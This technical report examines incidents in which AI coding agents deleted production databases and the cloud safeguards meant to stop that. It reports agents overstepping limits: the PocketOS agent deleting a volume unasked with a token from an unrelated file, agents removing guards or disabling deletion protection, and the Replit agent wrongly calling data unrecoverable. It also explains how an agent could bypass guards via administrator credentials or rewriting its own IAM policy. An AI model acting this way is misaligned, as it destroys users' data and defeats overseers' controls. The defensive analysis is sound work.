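He opened a support ticket around midnight, then upgraded to a support plan that promised a one-hour response and added about 10 percent to his cloud costs. Amazon replied within about 40 minutes and found a snapshot, a saved copy of the database, that his console didn't show. It made the snapshot available in his account about 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev then recreated the database from it, which restored the homework. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows.

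Other users can't count on a recovery like this. Grigorev didn't know the copy existed, couldn't restore it himself and had to consider that the data might be gone for good. He told Rootly that Amazon keeps deleted backups on its side, but he was describing his own case, not a guarantee from Amazon.

He made several changes afterwards:

- **Backups:** Copies now go to S3, outside both the database and Terraform's state. An automated job also restores the latest backup every night and runs a simple query to check that it works.
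- **Deletion guards:** He added destruction prevention to the database in Terraform and turned on Amazon's deletion protection. He acknowledges that someone can still disable both from the command line.
- **State:** The state file moved to S3, so a new laptop no longer starts with an empty one. He also gave AI Shipping Labs its own Terraform project.
- **The agent:** Claude Code may no longer run Terraform commands or write files in this setup. It can generate a plan, which Grigorev reviews before running the commands himself.

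The independent backups are probably the most valuable of these, because they would help after almost any kind of deletion. Moving the state to S3 prevents a repeat of the swap, since Terraform would normally read the file there instead of a copy unpacked into the folder. But it also lets `terraform destroy` in that folder reach production from any machine with the right credentials. On the night of the incident, the empty state on the new laptop had briefly prevented this.

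### Would prevent_destroy have stopped the command?

*Thinking of using AI with Terraform?* (Agunbiade, 2026) lists `prevent_destroy` among the controls that would have reduced the risk. Agunbiade works for Gruntwork, which sells a product for running Terraform in a controlled way, but the evidence supports him on this point. Terraform would very probably have rejected the plan if the database's block had contained the setting.

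This depends on the block being in the configuration when the agent ran the command, and it probably was. Terraform plans to create only resources that the configuration describes, so the long list in the first plan suggests that the laptop had the blocks for the whole platform. That would be expected, since Grigorev had added the new site to the existing setup. The archive contained the Terraform folder from the old computer, and any configuration files in it would probably have described the same database. The database's block should therefore have been there even if the agent unpacked those files over the newer ones. With the setting in that block, the whole command would have failed during planning, and the network and load balancers would have survived too.

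However, neither account describes the configuration files when the command ran. Grigorev writes that the older state replaced the current one, but he doesn't mention what happened to the other files. If the agent ran `terraform destroy` in a folder that had the production state but not the database's configuration block, `prevent_destroy` would not have protected the database. OpenTofu's `destroy = false` would have protected it in that case, because the setting would have been stored in the state file. Terraform had no equivalent in February.

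It is less clear how Grigorev and the agent would have responded to the error. Terraform had created the duplicates from the same blocks as the originals, so an error naming `aws_db_instance.courses`, the label in the earlier example, could equally have referred to a duplicate database or the real one. The Rails error is just as ambiguous for a copied production database. Grigorev and the agent both thought they were deleting duplicates, so they might have seen the guard as an obstacle to the cleanup and removed it. But the interrupted apply may not have created a second database, in which case an error about a database might have made Grigorev suspicious.

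The agent could also have edited the configuration to remove `prevent_destroy`, and in that permission mode Claude Code would not have asked Grigorev first. It had already been deleting resources through the AWS CLI, where `prevent_destroy` has no effect. Amazon's deletion protection would have blocked deletion of the database through either Terraform or the AWS CLI until someone turned the protection off.

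## Deletion protection on cloud databases

Amazon Web Services (AWS) introduced deletion protection for RDS in September 2018. The setting applies to a database instance, the hosted server that runs one or more databases. While it is on, RDS refuses every request to delete the instance, including requests from administrators. AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018) states that this covers requests made through the web console, the command line and the API.

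### How RDS refuses a deletion

Suppose the instance `courses-production` has deletion protection on and an agent runs this command:

```
aws rds delete-db-instance \
  --db-instance-identifier courses-production \
  --skip-final-snapshot \
  --delete-automated-backups
```

RDS returns an error and the instance keeps running. To delete it, the caller first has to send a different request:

```
aws rds modify-db-instance \
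  --db-instance-identifier courses-production \
  --no-deletion-protection
```

According to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, this change causes no outage. If the agent then repeats the first command, RDS deletes the instance.

Unlike a `--force` flag, this override is a separate operation, which an account's permissions can block. It also applies to only one instance, whereas the variable that disables the Rails check works on any database. However, if someone turns protection off and then decides not to delete the instance, it stays unprotected until someone turns protection back on.

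RDS stores the deletion protection setting with the instance, so it still applies if an agent removes the database's block from the Terraform configuration or swaps the state file. Terraform then plans the deletion, but RDS rejects it when Terraform tries to carry it out. The `prevent_destroy` error comes earlier, during planning. In a deletion like the one at DataTalks.Club, RDS would have kept the database, but Terraform could have deleted the load balancers before RDS returned the error.

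### Databases that start without protection

Whether a new instance has deletion protection by default depends on how someone creates it. In 2018, the AWS console turned protection on only for users who chose its "production" option, but it now does so by default for every instance created there. In the API, *CreateDBInstance* leaves protection off unless the request turns it on. The same default applies to the AWS CLI, which sends the same request.

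Agents usually create databases through the command line or Terraform, so they get the weaker default. The Terraform example for `courses-production` in the previous section would create an unprotected instance unless the developer added `deletion_protection = true`, which turns on the setting in RDS.

Aurora, Amazon's own database engine, works differently because its data belongs to a cluster, a group of instances that share storage. Protection applies to the cluster, but callers can still delete individual instances in it. Deleting them can take an application offline, but the shared data remains. In the console, AWS blocks deletion of the last instance in a protected cluster.

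### What happens to the backups

When deleting an RDS instance, the caller also chooses whether RDS takes a final snapshot and whether it keeps the automated backups.

| Copy of the data | After the instance is deleted |
|---|---|
| Final snapshot | Exists only if the caller asked for one; RDS keeps it until someone deletes it |
| Automated backups in the same region | RDS deletes them, or keeps them for the rest of their retention period if the caller asked for that |
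| Automated backups copied to another region | RDS keeps them even if the caller did not ask for that |
| Manual snapshots | RDS keeps them until someone deletes them |

The command at the start of this section skips the final snapshot and deletes the automated backups, so only manual snapshots and copies in other regions would survive. Deletion protection prevents this by blocking the whole request.

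Retained automated backups expire after a set period, which defaults to one day for instances created through the API and can be at most 35 days. With the one-day default, if an agent deletes a database on Friday and the team notices on Monday, the backups may already have expired. A final snapshot doesn't expire, but RDS can take one only while the instance's status is "Available".

AWS advises customers who delete an instance by accident to contact its support team immediately, because recovery "might be possible for up to six days". Grigorev recovered his data this way. Unlike with delayed deletion, the customer can't cancel the operation, and AWS doesn't promise that recovery will work.

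### Google Cloud SQL's two settings

Cloud SQL, Google's equivalent of RDS, also has deletion protection that the service enforces. The API field is `deletionProtectionEnabled`. Running `gcloud sql instances patch` with the flag `--no-deletion-protection` turns the protection off, according to Google Cloud's *Prevent deletion of an instance*.

Terraform manages Google's services through a provider, a plugin that translates resource blocks into API requests. The Google provider has two protection settings with similar names. The defaults in the table come from Terraform's *google_sql_database_instance*, the reference for an older version of the provider.

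| Setting in the Terraform block | Default | Stops deletion through Terraform? | Stops deletion through the API, `gcloud` or the console? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `deletion_protection` | `true` | Yes | No |
| `settings.deletion_protection_enabled` | `false` | Yes | Yes |

In Terraform, `deletion_protection = true` on a Cloud SQL database only stops Terraform from deleting it. An agent can still delete the database with `gcloud sql instances delete`, though a developer who sees the setting may think it blocks every caller. The name is especially confusing for teams that use both Google Cloud and AWS, because on an RDS database the service itself enforces `deletion_protection`.

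Google Cloud's *Deletion behaviors*, a guide for people who work on its Terraform provider, explains how a resource can end up with two deletion protection settings, one in Terraform and one in the API. Google wants Terraform to protect databases by default because they could be replaced by accident, but new protection fields in an API usually default to off so that requests from existing programs keep working. The guide recommends merging the two settings in the provider's next major version. *DatabaseInstance* (2026), a reference for Pulumi, another infrastructure tool with the same settings, still listed both in August 2026.

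The sources disagree about whether deletion protection is on by default for databases created with Terraform. Google Cloud states that it is off unless someone creates the instance with the console or Terraform, which suggests that Terraform turns on the service's protection, but the Terraform provider reference lists the default for that setting as `false`. Google's page may mean the Terraform-only setting, or the default may have changed in a newer provider version. A team can avoid the uncertainty by setting both explicitly, then checking the instance with `gcloud sql instances describe`.

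The two settings also confuse people who want to delete a database. In June 2025, the Pulumi user bored-kangaroo-88486 (2025) turned protection off, confirmed in Google's console that it was off, and still got an error when trying to destroy the database. The user had probably turned off the service's setting but left the tool's setting on.

### Lifting the Terraform-only setting

`deletion_protection` on Cloud SQL is a client-side guard, but unlike `prevent_destroy`, it still applies after someone deletes the resource block, because Terraform reads its value from the state. Google Cloud's *Manage standard backups* tells users to turn the protection off by changing the value to `false` and running `terraform apply` to record the change, and then to run `terraform destroy`.

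An agent can turn off deletion protection and delete a database in under a minute, and the error message includes the first step. The HashiCorp forum thread *How to prevent google_sql_database_instance to be replaced* quotes the message, which ends "Set it to false to proceed with instance deletion". Terraform was trying to replace the poster's Cloud SQL database every time they applied a change. They did not want to delete anything and asked how to stop the error.

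Deletion protection kept the users' data safe, but they saw it as a fault in their setup. An agent asked to remove the error could follow the error message's advice, and the next apply would then replace the database. The right fix is to find out which setting is forcing the replacement.

Agents may also pick up the override from sample code. Google's example of a database with automated backups sets `deletion_protection = false`, with a comment explaining the difference between the two settings. This suits a tutorial because the reader will want to delete the database afterwards. But if someone copies that line unchanged into a real project, the new database won't have Terraform's deletion protection.

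### An instance and the data inside it

Deletion protection on both clouds covers the instance, but not the databases, tables and rows inside it. If a developer points Prisma at a protected RDS instance and an agent runs `prisma migrate reset`, Prisma sends SQL statements directly to the database server, which drops the tables if the account's permissions allow it. Deletion protection doesn't block this because RDS never receives a request to delete the instance. The console still shows the instance as healthy and protected, even though its database is empty.

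Deletion protection also would not have prevented `DROP TABLE` sent through `psql`, `User.delete_all` in a Rails console or the `db:push` command in the Replit incident. The SQL account's permissions can prevent such commands. In PostgreSQL, an account generally has to own a table to drop it, so an agent that only needs to query and edit rows can use an account that owns no tables, though that account could still delete every row if it has permission to delete rows.

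Data lost in a reset is usually easier to recover than data lost when an instance is deleted, because the automated backups remain. The team can restore the database to a point shortly before the reset if someone notices the loss within the retention period, which is only one day by default in the API.

Google lists other operations that its deletion protection does not prevent. A caller can still stop, restart or edit a protected Cloud SQL instance and delete its backups. Deleting the Google Cloud project also deletes the instance, and unpaid bills can lead to its deletion. An agent with broad permissions could therefore delete the backups and then empty the tables without triggering the guard.

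### Separating the right to unprotect from the right to delete

Requiring a second request prevents many accidents, even when the caller has permission to make both. When someone deletes a Terraform block by mistake, Terraform sends RDS a request to delete the database but doesn't turn off deletion protection first. Someone has to turn it off deliberately, and may notice while doing so that the target is the production database.

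The second request is a much weaker barrier to an agent that has already decided that deleting the database is correct, because the agent may treat the error as one more step in the task. Grigorev, who turned on guards in both Terraform and AWS after his incident, values the friction they add. An agent can get past that friction with one more command, without the time and thought a person would spend.

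The barrier becomes real when the agent's account can't turn protection off. In IAM, AWS's permission system, a policy lists the actions that an identity may or may not perform. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon RDS* explains that an action usually controls the API operation with the same name. Modifying an instance and deleting one are separate operations, so a policy can allow one and deny the other:

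```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["rds:Describe*", "rds:DeleteDBInstance"],
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "rds:ModifyDBInstance",
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

An agent with this policy can inspect databases and delete unprotected ones, such as those left over from tests. If it tries to delete `courses-production`, RDS rejects the request because protection is on. If it then tries to turn protection off, IAM rejects that request, even if another policy allows the agent to modify instances, because the `Deny` statement takes precedence. An administrator with a different identity has to turn protection off.

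Denying `ModifyDBInstance` also blocks almost every other change to an instance, including resizing it. An agent that manages infrastructure through Terraform needs this permission for routine work, so it is more practical to allow modification and deny `rds:DeleteDBInstance`. The agent could still turn protection off, but it couldn't delete the instance. Another identity might then delete a database that everyone assumes is protected. A team can also limit a `Deny` statement to its production instances by listing them under `Resource`, which leaves the agent free to manage test databases.

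Even with a suitable policy, this separation fails if the agent can use a more powerful identity. Developers often keep several sets of AWS credentials on one machine, and the AWS CLI lets the caller choose between them with the `--profile` flag. An agent that can read an administrator's credentials can use them to turn protection off. An agent that is allowed to change IAM policies can also turn it off, by first rewriting its own policy.

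Google Cloud also has separate permissions for turning off deletion protection and for deleting the resource. Turning off a Cloud SQL instance's protection requires `cloudsql.instances.update`, the same permission as any other edit, so any identity that can edit the instance can also unprotect it. For virtual machines, according to Google Cloud's *Prevent accidental VM deletion*, only a user whose role includes `compute.instances.create` can turn protection off, so an identity that can delete machines but not create them can't unprotect one.

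A team that can't separate the permissions can at least monitor for changes to deletion protection. Elastic's *AWS RDS DB Instance or Cluster Deletion Protection Disabled* (2024) is a security detection rule that raises an alert whenever someone turns the protection off. This is rare on a production database, so the rule should produce few false alarms. But RDS imposes no wait between turning off protection and deleting the database, so an agent can send both requests within seconds. The alert is therefore more likely to help the team contact AWS support quickly than to help it stop the deletion.

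### Render's protected environments

Since April 2024, Render, a service for hosting web applications, has let teams mark an environment, such as production, as protected. According to Render's *Designate environments as protected to prevent destructive actions* (2024), only team members with the Admin role can then delete the environment or anything in it.

Members without the Admin role also can't move a database out of the protected environment, which would otherwise be an easy way around the restriction. Nor can they open a shell on a service there or change that service's environment variables. Blocking the shell gives the data some protection that an RDS deletion flag doesn't, because a shell on a running application usually has access to its database credentials. A member who already has the connection string can still send SQL from elsewhere, unless the database's network rules block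 the connection.

An agent using an ordinary member's account can't remove Render's restriction, because there is no setting to turn off. The restriction doesn't apply to Admins, so it wouldn't stop an agent on a small team where everyone is an Admin. RDS would still reject that agent's first attempt to delete a protected database.

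## Railway's delayed deletion, first missing from its API

RDS and Render protect a database by refusing to delete it. Railway, another service for hosting web applications, accepts the request but keeps the data for 48 hours so the owner can cancel the deletion. Until late April 2026, this delay applied to volumes only when someone deleted them in Railway's web dashboard. Deleting a volume through Railway's API destroyed it immediately.

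### Two ways to delete the same volume

A database on Railway keeps its files on a volume, a virtual disk that Railway attaches to the service running the database, so deleting the volume deletes the data.

In March 2025, Railway began waiting 48 hours before deleting a project, because customers kept asking it to restore projects they had deleted by accident and it could only sometimes do so (Railway, 2025). Volumes deleted in the dashboard had the same 48-hour wait, during which Railway kept the volume in a queue and emailed a link to restore it.

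Railway's API uses GraphQL, a language for requests to web services, which calls a request that changes something a mutation. The one that deletes a volume is short:

`mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }`

The `volumeDelete` mutation identifies the volume by its ID, with no name or environment such as staging or production. According to Railway's *Public API*, the dashboard runs on the same API, so the two outcomes came from different operations within it. In the forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, started by sungkhum, a member of Railway's staff explained that the dashboard's deletions went through a path with a grace period and `volumeDelete` did not. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* did warn that the mutation would "permanently delete the volume and all its data".

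*ACCIDENTAL CLI DELETION* describes a similar gap for whole projects. A customer had used Railway's command-line tool to delete a project containing a business's live database, and staff replied that such deletions bypass the trash and are permanent.

Ordinary software can make this kind of mistake too. In *Help! prod project accidentally deleted*, aqlong described a cleanup function in a staging environment that shared an API token with production. The function deleted the production project because the staging database didn't list it as active. Railway restored the project that morning, but it was gone again by the end of the day.

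### The wrong volume on 13 April

The customer antjanlaban (2026) reports in *Postgres volume lost* that their PostgreSQL service wouldn't start because two volumes were attached at the same path. At about 20:40 UTC on 13 April, the customer used `volumeDelete` to delete the one that held the production data.

The customer asked whether Railway could recover anything, even a snapshot from its own infrastructure. A Railway employee answered that the mutation deletes immediately and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. Nothing in the thread suggests that an AI agent was involved, and a person could easily have picked the wrong one of two volumes with the same path. In the dashboard, the same mistake would have caused some downtime, but the customer could have reversed the deletion by clicking the restoration link.

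### The PocketOS deletion on 24 April

Eleven days later, a coding agent deleted the production volume of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, an AI code editor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, his account of the deletion, on X the next day.

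According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into mismatched credentials. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It looked for an API token, found one in a file unrelated to the task and sent `volumeDelete` with `curl`, a general tool for web requests. The deletion took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume. Like the Replit agent's claim that it had panicked, this explanation is weak evidence of why the command ran. But Railway's API makes such an error easy. It distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume as it exists in one environment, and `volumeDelete` takes the volume's ID. meirelon later searched the API for an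 operation that deletes a single instance and found none, as described in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*.

PocketOS had written safety rules for the agent, and Crane concludes that such prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". On Saturday morning, his customers, the rental companies, had no record of the people arriving to pick up cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup, then spent the day helping the companies reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

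### Crane's account and Railway's

Railway replied on 28 April with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab of its developer relations team. Abdelwahab and Crane agree on the command and on where the agent got the token, but disagree about what the token could have been limited to and what happened to the backups.

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains. He writes that Railway never warned him the token could also delete volumes, and that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it has unlimited rights. Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens already existed. Crane's was an account token, which covers everything its owner can reach, while a workspace token covers one team's workspace and a project token can cover a single environment. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's interface didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest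 route gave the token more access than the work required.

Crane was therefore wrong that nobody could restrict a token to one environment. A project token for staging should not have worked on a production volume. But he was right that these tokens can't be limited by operation, so he couldn't have made one that could change domains but not delete volumes. Railway did limit operations for OAuth tokens, which an outside application receives when a user logs in and approves a list of permissions. In a thread started by brezzy1337, a Railway employee said that an OAuth token needs an admin permission to delete anything, while personal API tokens bypass this check.

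Crane also objected that the API asked for no confirmation. Abdelwahab describes this as the agreement that automated deployment scripts rely on, in which the API runs the mutation an authenticated caller sends. Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, such as typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name would have been a weak barrier here, because the agent could have looked it up through the same API. Approval on a separate device would probably have stopped the agent, but it would also hold up every script that routinely deletes volumes.

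The disagreement about backups is harder to settle. Crane believed the backups were gone because Railway stores them in the volume they protect. He quoted a line that is still in Railway's *Backups* documentation: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Abdelwahab writes that `volumeDelete` performed a cascading delete, which removes a record and the records that depend on it. This made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. He adds that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site in case of hardware failure, whether or not a customer has set up backups.

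Railway recovered the data. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that this took 30 minutes from the time he connected with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*), and Crane gave the same figure. That figure excludes the wait beforehand. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. Neither Cooper nor Abdelwahab specifies which kind of backup the data came from.

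PocketOS could neither see nor restore the copy that saved it, as with Grigorev's snapshot at Amazon. Railway didn't mention disaster backups when it replied to antjanlaban in April, although that customer had asked for exactly such a copy.

### What Railway changed

By 28 April, Railway had changed `volumeDelete` so that it also waits 48 hours, and had delayed the deletion of the backups. Railway announced the change on 1 May in its *Changelog #0288* (2026), which opens with the line "One curl shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database". Existing scripts didn't have to change, because the mutation takes the same input and still returns `true`.

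Forum threads from August show how the new rule works in practice. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, the user alfer-svg (2026) reported that several attempts to delete an unwanted volume had failed. Railway's support bot replied that one attempt had succeeded and that the volume was in the 48-hour delay before deletion. According to the bot, nobody can shorten this delay, including Railway's staff. The delay therefore appears to have no override, unlike deletion protection on RDS, which has one that an agent can find and use.

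Abdelwahab wrote that "all deletes now soft delete for 48 hours". This doesn't seem to have been true of whole projects deleted with the command-line tool. In *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, whoszsubham (2026) described clearing out empty duplicate projects on 18 June and also deleting the live one, along with data belonging to active Shopify merchants. Railway's staff replied that deletions through the command line and the API were immediate and permanent. The volume had no backups, so the data might be recoverable only if the underlying storage hadn't yet been cleared.

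| Operation | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a volume in the dashboard | Restorable for 48 hours | Restorable for 48 hours |
| Delete a volume through the API | Immediate | Restorable for 48 hours |
| Delete a project in the dashboard | Restorable for 48 hours | Restorable for 48 hours |
| Delete a project with the command-line tool | Immediate | Immediate in June 2026, according to staff; unclear since |

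The last entry is unclear because Railway describes the deletion as permanent on its reference page for `railway delete`, but as "scheduled by Railway" in help text in the source code of its command-line tool, version 5.7.0. Treating the command as permanent is safest. The flag `--yes` skips the confirmation prompt, but an account with two-factor authentication also needs a one-time code, which is close to what Crane asked for. The command-line tool checks for the code, so a request sent directly to the API might avoid this check.

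In August, Railway's volume documentation still had a warning to API users that `volumeDelete` was permanent, with no mention of the 48-hour delay. An agent that reads this page will expect an immediate deletion, which may make it more careful. But it may also tell a user who wants the data back that it can't be recovered, as the Replit agent wrongly told Lemkin.

Token scopes have changed less. Railway's current documentation lists the same account, workspace, project and OAuth tokens that Abdelwahab described, and still no personal token limited to certain operations. For agents, he recommends Railway's remote server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside tools. The server gives AI tools a fixed set of operations. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects to share, and no token stays on disk. Abdelwahab claims that this makes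 it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but an agent that also has a shell can still use any older token it finds, as the one at PocketOS did.

### Protection without identifying the caller

A guard that refuses deletions has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones when they arrive. Rails does this with a marker in the database, and RDS with a setting that someone turned on earlier. In the PocketOS case, Railway received a valid token and the ID of an existing volume, just as it would have in a request to delete an abandoned test volume.

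With delayed deletion, Railway accepts all these requests, and the owner can correct a mistake once its effects are visible. Railway doesn't need to tell the requests apart or work out whether a person, a script or an agent sent them. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so under the new rule he could have used the restoration link that afternoon instead of waiting for Railway to find a backup. antjanlaban, who also knew which volume was missing, could have done the same.

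A delay also causes less trouble for people who meant to delete something. Unlike users of `prevent_destroy` or Cloud SQL's deletion protection, they get no error, so they have no reason to add an override to their scripts or agent instructions.

### Outages and missed deadlines

Delayed deletion preserves the data but doesn't keep the application running. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a team deleted the volume of a development database it was still using. The team tried to reattach the volume with the command-line tool, which reported success, but the files remained inaccessible. Railway's support bot explained that a volume in this state is frozen until someone uses the restoration link emailed to the workspace's administrators. By then the team had given up on the data. A deletion-protection flag would have prevented both the outage and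 the loss.

The API and the command-line tool made the recovery option easy to miss. meirelon deleted an unwanted volume, saw that it was still listed and kept trying to delete it, because neither response mentioned the 48-hour retention period. The volume wasn't attached to any service, so the dashboard didn't show it either. meirelon suggested that the message read "queued for deletion" and include the retention period. This would help agents too, since the response may be their only information about whether a mistake can be undone.

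Forty-eight hours is also short, since a volume deleted on a Friday evening is gone by Sunday evening, before most teams are back at work. In *Need to restore a deleted project with production data*, a customer asked for help with a client's live database after the period had ended, and a Railway employee replied that the company keeps no snapshots after that. Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects* describes a 30-day recovery period for whole projects, though a project becomes unusable as soon as someone shuts it down.

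Even 30 days wouldn't help with data that nobody checks. In *Postgres and Redis volumes deleted from an active project*, santiago-restrepo (2026) describes returning in August to a project left idle since about February and finding both volumes missing. Railway had removed them after the subscription lapsed, and they held the only copy of the user's workflows.

For such cases a team needs a backup that doesn't depend on the volume. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends scheduled exports to storage outside the project, because only these survive the permanent deletion of a volume or project. It also describes point-in-time recovery, which can restore a database to its state just before a `DROP TABLE`. Delayed deletion can't undo a `DROP TABLE`, because the statement leaves the volume in place.

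The delay doesn't cover wiping a volume either, which empties it without deleting it. In *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026), a customer asked for help after replacing a PostgreSQL volume. Railway's staff replied that a deleted volume would have a restoration link, but that the data couldn't be recovered if the customer had wiped the volume instead.

### Storage limits and data that must be erased

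Keeping deleted data for two extra days usually costs very little. meirelon's leftover volume, for example, held about 116 MB and cost roughly two cents a month. Storage limits can cause more trouble. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a user on Railway's free plan deleted a service and couldn't reinstall it because the old volume still counted toward the limit, and the only solution was to wait. An automated process that creates and deletes many test databases could run into the same problem.

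A mandatory wait is also a problem when someone needs data erased quickly, for instance after copying customer records into the wrong system. On Railway, the owner can wipe the volume or delete the rows with SQL before deleting the volume itself. The delay doesn't apply to either method, so an agent that has mistaken its target could also use them to destroy data immediately.

Roboflow, a platform for building computer-vision models, keeps deleted items in a trash folder for 30 days. A user who needs them erased sooner can delete them permanently, but only on a page of its web application, not through the API, the Python library or the command-line tool. An agent that finds a Roboflow token on disk can therefore use it to move a dataset to the trash but not to empty the trash. An agent that controls a browser in which the user is logged in could still empty it.

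## How command-line tools detect an AI agent

Delayed deletion works the same way for every caller. Some command-line tools instead try to detect whether an AI agent started them, usually with a small open-source library that looks for environment variables set by agent harnesses. Most tool authors use the result to change how output looks, so a wrong result does little harm. An error is more serious in Prisma, where the result affects whether a deletion goes ahead.

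### How a marker reaches the tool

When one process starts another, the new process normally receives a copy of the first one's environment variables. It can change its copy without affecting the original, and it passes the copy on to any process it starts.

According to Anthropic's reference page *Environment variables*, Claude Code sets `CLAUDECODE` to `1` in the shells it starts. If the agent runs `npm run db:reset`, the shell starts npm, npm starts the project's script, and the script starts the database tool. Each process passes a copy of its environment variables to the next, so the database tool receives `CLAUDECODE=1` even though Claude Code didn't start it directly.

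Harnesses differ in which processes they mark. Claude Code doesn't set the variable for hooks, commands the user configures to run automatically at certain points in a session. Crush, another coding agent, does mark them, according to the code change *feat(hooks): propagate CRUSH/AGENT env vars to builtin shell*. If a hook runs a tool that resets a test database, that tool can detect an agent under Crush but not under Claude Code. Either choice is defensible, because the user wrote the command and the harness only ran it.

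### The order in which a library looks

The Rust library *is-ai-agent 0.5.0*, published by the developer sdairs, checks four kinds of signal. In simplified form:

```
function detect(env, files):
    for name in [AGENT, AI_AGENT]:
        if env[name] names a known agent:
            return that agent

    for (name, agent) in product_variables:
        if env[name] is not empty:        # e.g. CLAUDECODE
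            return agent

    if files contain "/opt/.devin":
        return "Devin"

    if env[AGENT] or env[AI_AGENT] is a bare "yes", such as 1:
        return "unknown agent"

    return none
```

The library checks the general variables first because they can identify the agent by name. The order of the product variables also matters, because some agents set another agent's variable. Amp sets `CLAUDECODE` for compatibility, and Qwen Code, a modified copy of Gemini CLI, still sets `GEMINI_CLI`. The library therefore checks for Amp before Claude Code and for Qwen Code before Gemini CLI. This order affects usage statistics but not guards, which only have to detect that some agent is present.

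The library uses the file check to recognize Devin, Cognition's agent, by the path `/opt/.devin`. It considers values such as `AGENT=1` last because they don't identify the agent. In *is-ai-agent 0.2.0*, any value of `AGENT` took priority, so an agent that set both `AGENT=1` and its own variable, as OpenCode does, was reported as unknown. The newer order identifies OpenCode.

If the function returns `none`, that means only that it found no marker. The function returns `none` for a nightly script as well as for a person at a keyboard.

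A library can also search the parent processes for a program with an agent's name. The JavaScript library *agent-cli-detector* offers this as an experimental option, off by default, because some sandboxes block the command that lists processes and process names depend on how the user launched the agent. Its developers have tested the option only on macOS.

### Three libraries and their lists

Vercel, which hosts web applications, publishes `@vercel/detect-agent` for JavaScript. Its documentation for version 1.0.0 listed six agents or environments: Cursor, Claude Code, Devin, Gemini CLI, Codex and Replit. Snyk's *@vercel/detect-agent* page dates that version to September 2025 and shows five releases between 9 March and 17 April 2026. By August, the Python port *detect-agent 0.6.0* (2026), which copies Vercel's rules file, supported 19 agents or environments.

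The PHP library `laravel/agent-detector` began as a personal project, Chhajed's *shipfastlabs / agent-detector*, which listed nine entries. The version Laravel (2026) released in April listed 15, and by November the documentation, still available under the old package name shipfastlabs, listed 28.

| Library | General variable it reads | Earlier list | Later list |
|---|---|---|---|
| `@vercel/detect-agent` | `AI_AGENT` | 6 (September 2025) | 19 (August 2026) |
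| `laravel/agent-detector` | `AI_AGENT` | 9 (first package) | 28 (November 2026) |
| `is-ai-agent` | `AGENT` and `AI_AGENT` | 11 (version 0.1.0) | 30 (version 0.5.0) |

The totals aren't strictly comparable, because `is-ai-agent` counts Cursor and its command-line version separately, and Laravel does the same with two versions of Kiro. But they still show how quickly a list becomes outdated. *is-ai-agent 0.1.0* had no entry for GitHub Copilot or Replit.

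Detection rules also need updates for agents they already cover. According to Vercel's changelog, two of the spring releases added variables for Codex and Cursor, which were already on the list. A library can therefore fail to detect an agent that its documentation names. Turborepo, a build tool, copied Vercel's rules but had to add a variable for OpenCode. According to Turborepo's *feat: Add AI coding agent detection telemetry*, current versions of OpenCode set `OPENCODE`, but Vercel's rules checked only `OPENCODE_CLIENT`.

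The three libraries detect different sets of agents. In their latest lists, only Laravel's library includes Windsurf, and only `is-ai-agent` includes Warp. Vercel's and Laravel's libraries detect JetBrains' agent Junie, but `is-ai-agent` doesn't. If a harness sets only `AGENT=1`, `is-ai-agent` reports an unknown agent. The documentation of the other two doesn't mention that variable.

Detection packages have also disagreed about what counts as evidence of an agent. The early PHP package and `is-ai-agent` 0.2.0 both treated `CURSOR_TRACE_ID` as proof of Cursor's agent, but that variable can also be set when a person types in Cursor's built-in terminal. Laravel's later lists leave it out. `is-ai-agent` 0.5.0 accepts it only if `PAGER`, which names the program for displaying long output, is also set to `head -n 10000 | cat`. A Cursor user had found that difference by comparing the variables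 in the agent's shell with those in an ordinary one, and described it in the forum thread *Add AGENT=1 Environment Variable for Composer Runs*. The user said that relying on it was neither a good long-term solution nor a stable one, since Cursor could change the setting at any time.

### AI_AGENT, AGENT and the lack of a standard

If every harness set the same variable, these lists would be mostly unnecessary. Automated build services already share one, `CI=true`, which many tools check before showing a prompt or progress bar. There are two competing names for an equivalent variable for agents.

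Vercel promotes the variable `AI_AGENT`, whose value is the tool's name with an optional version number, as in `devin@1`. The rival proposal, `AGENT`, comes from an issue in the repository for AGENTS.md, a file format for giving coding agents instructions about a project. *The race to standardize how coding agents announce themselves* (mrexodia, 2026) dates the issue to 8 January 2026 and lists its open questions, including which name to use and whether the variable should cover all automation or only AI. An AI research tool generated that summary, so its details need checking against the issue.

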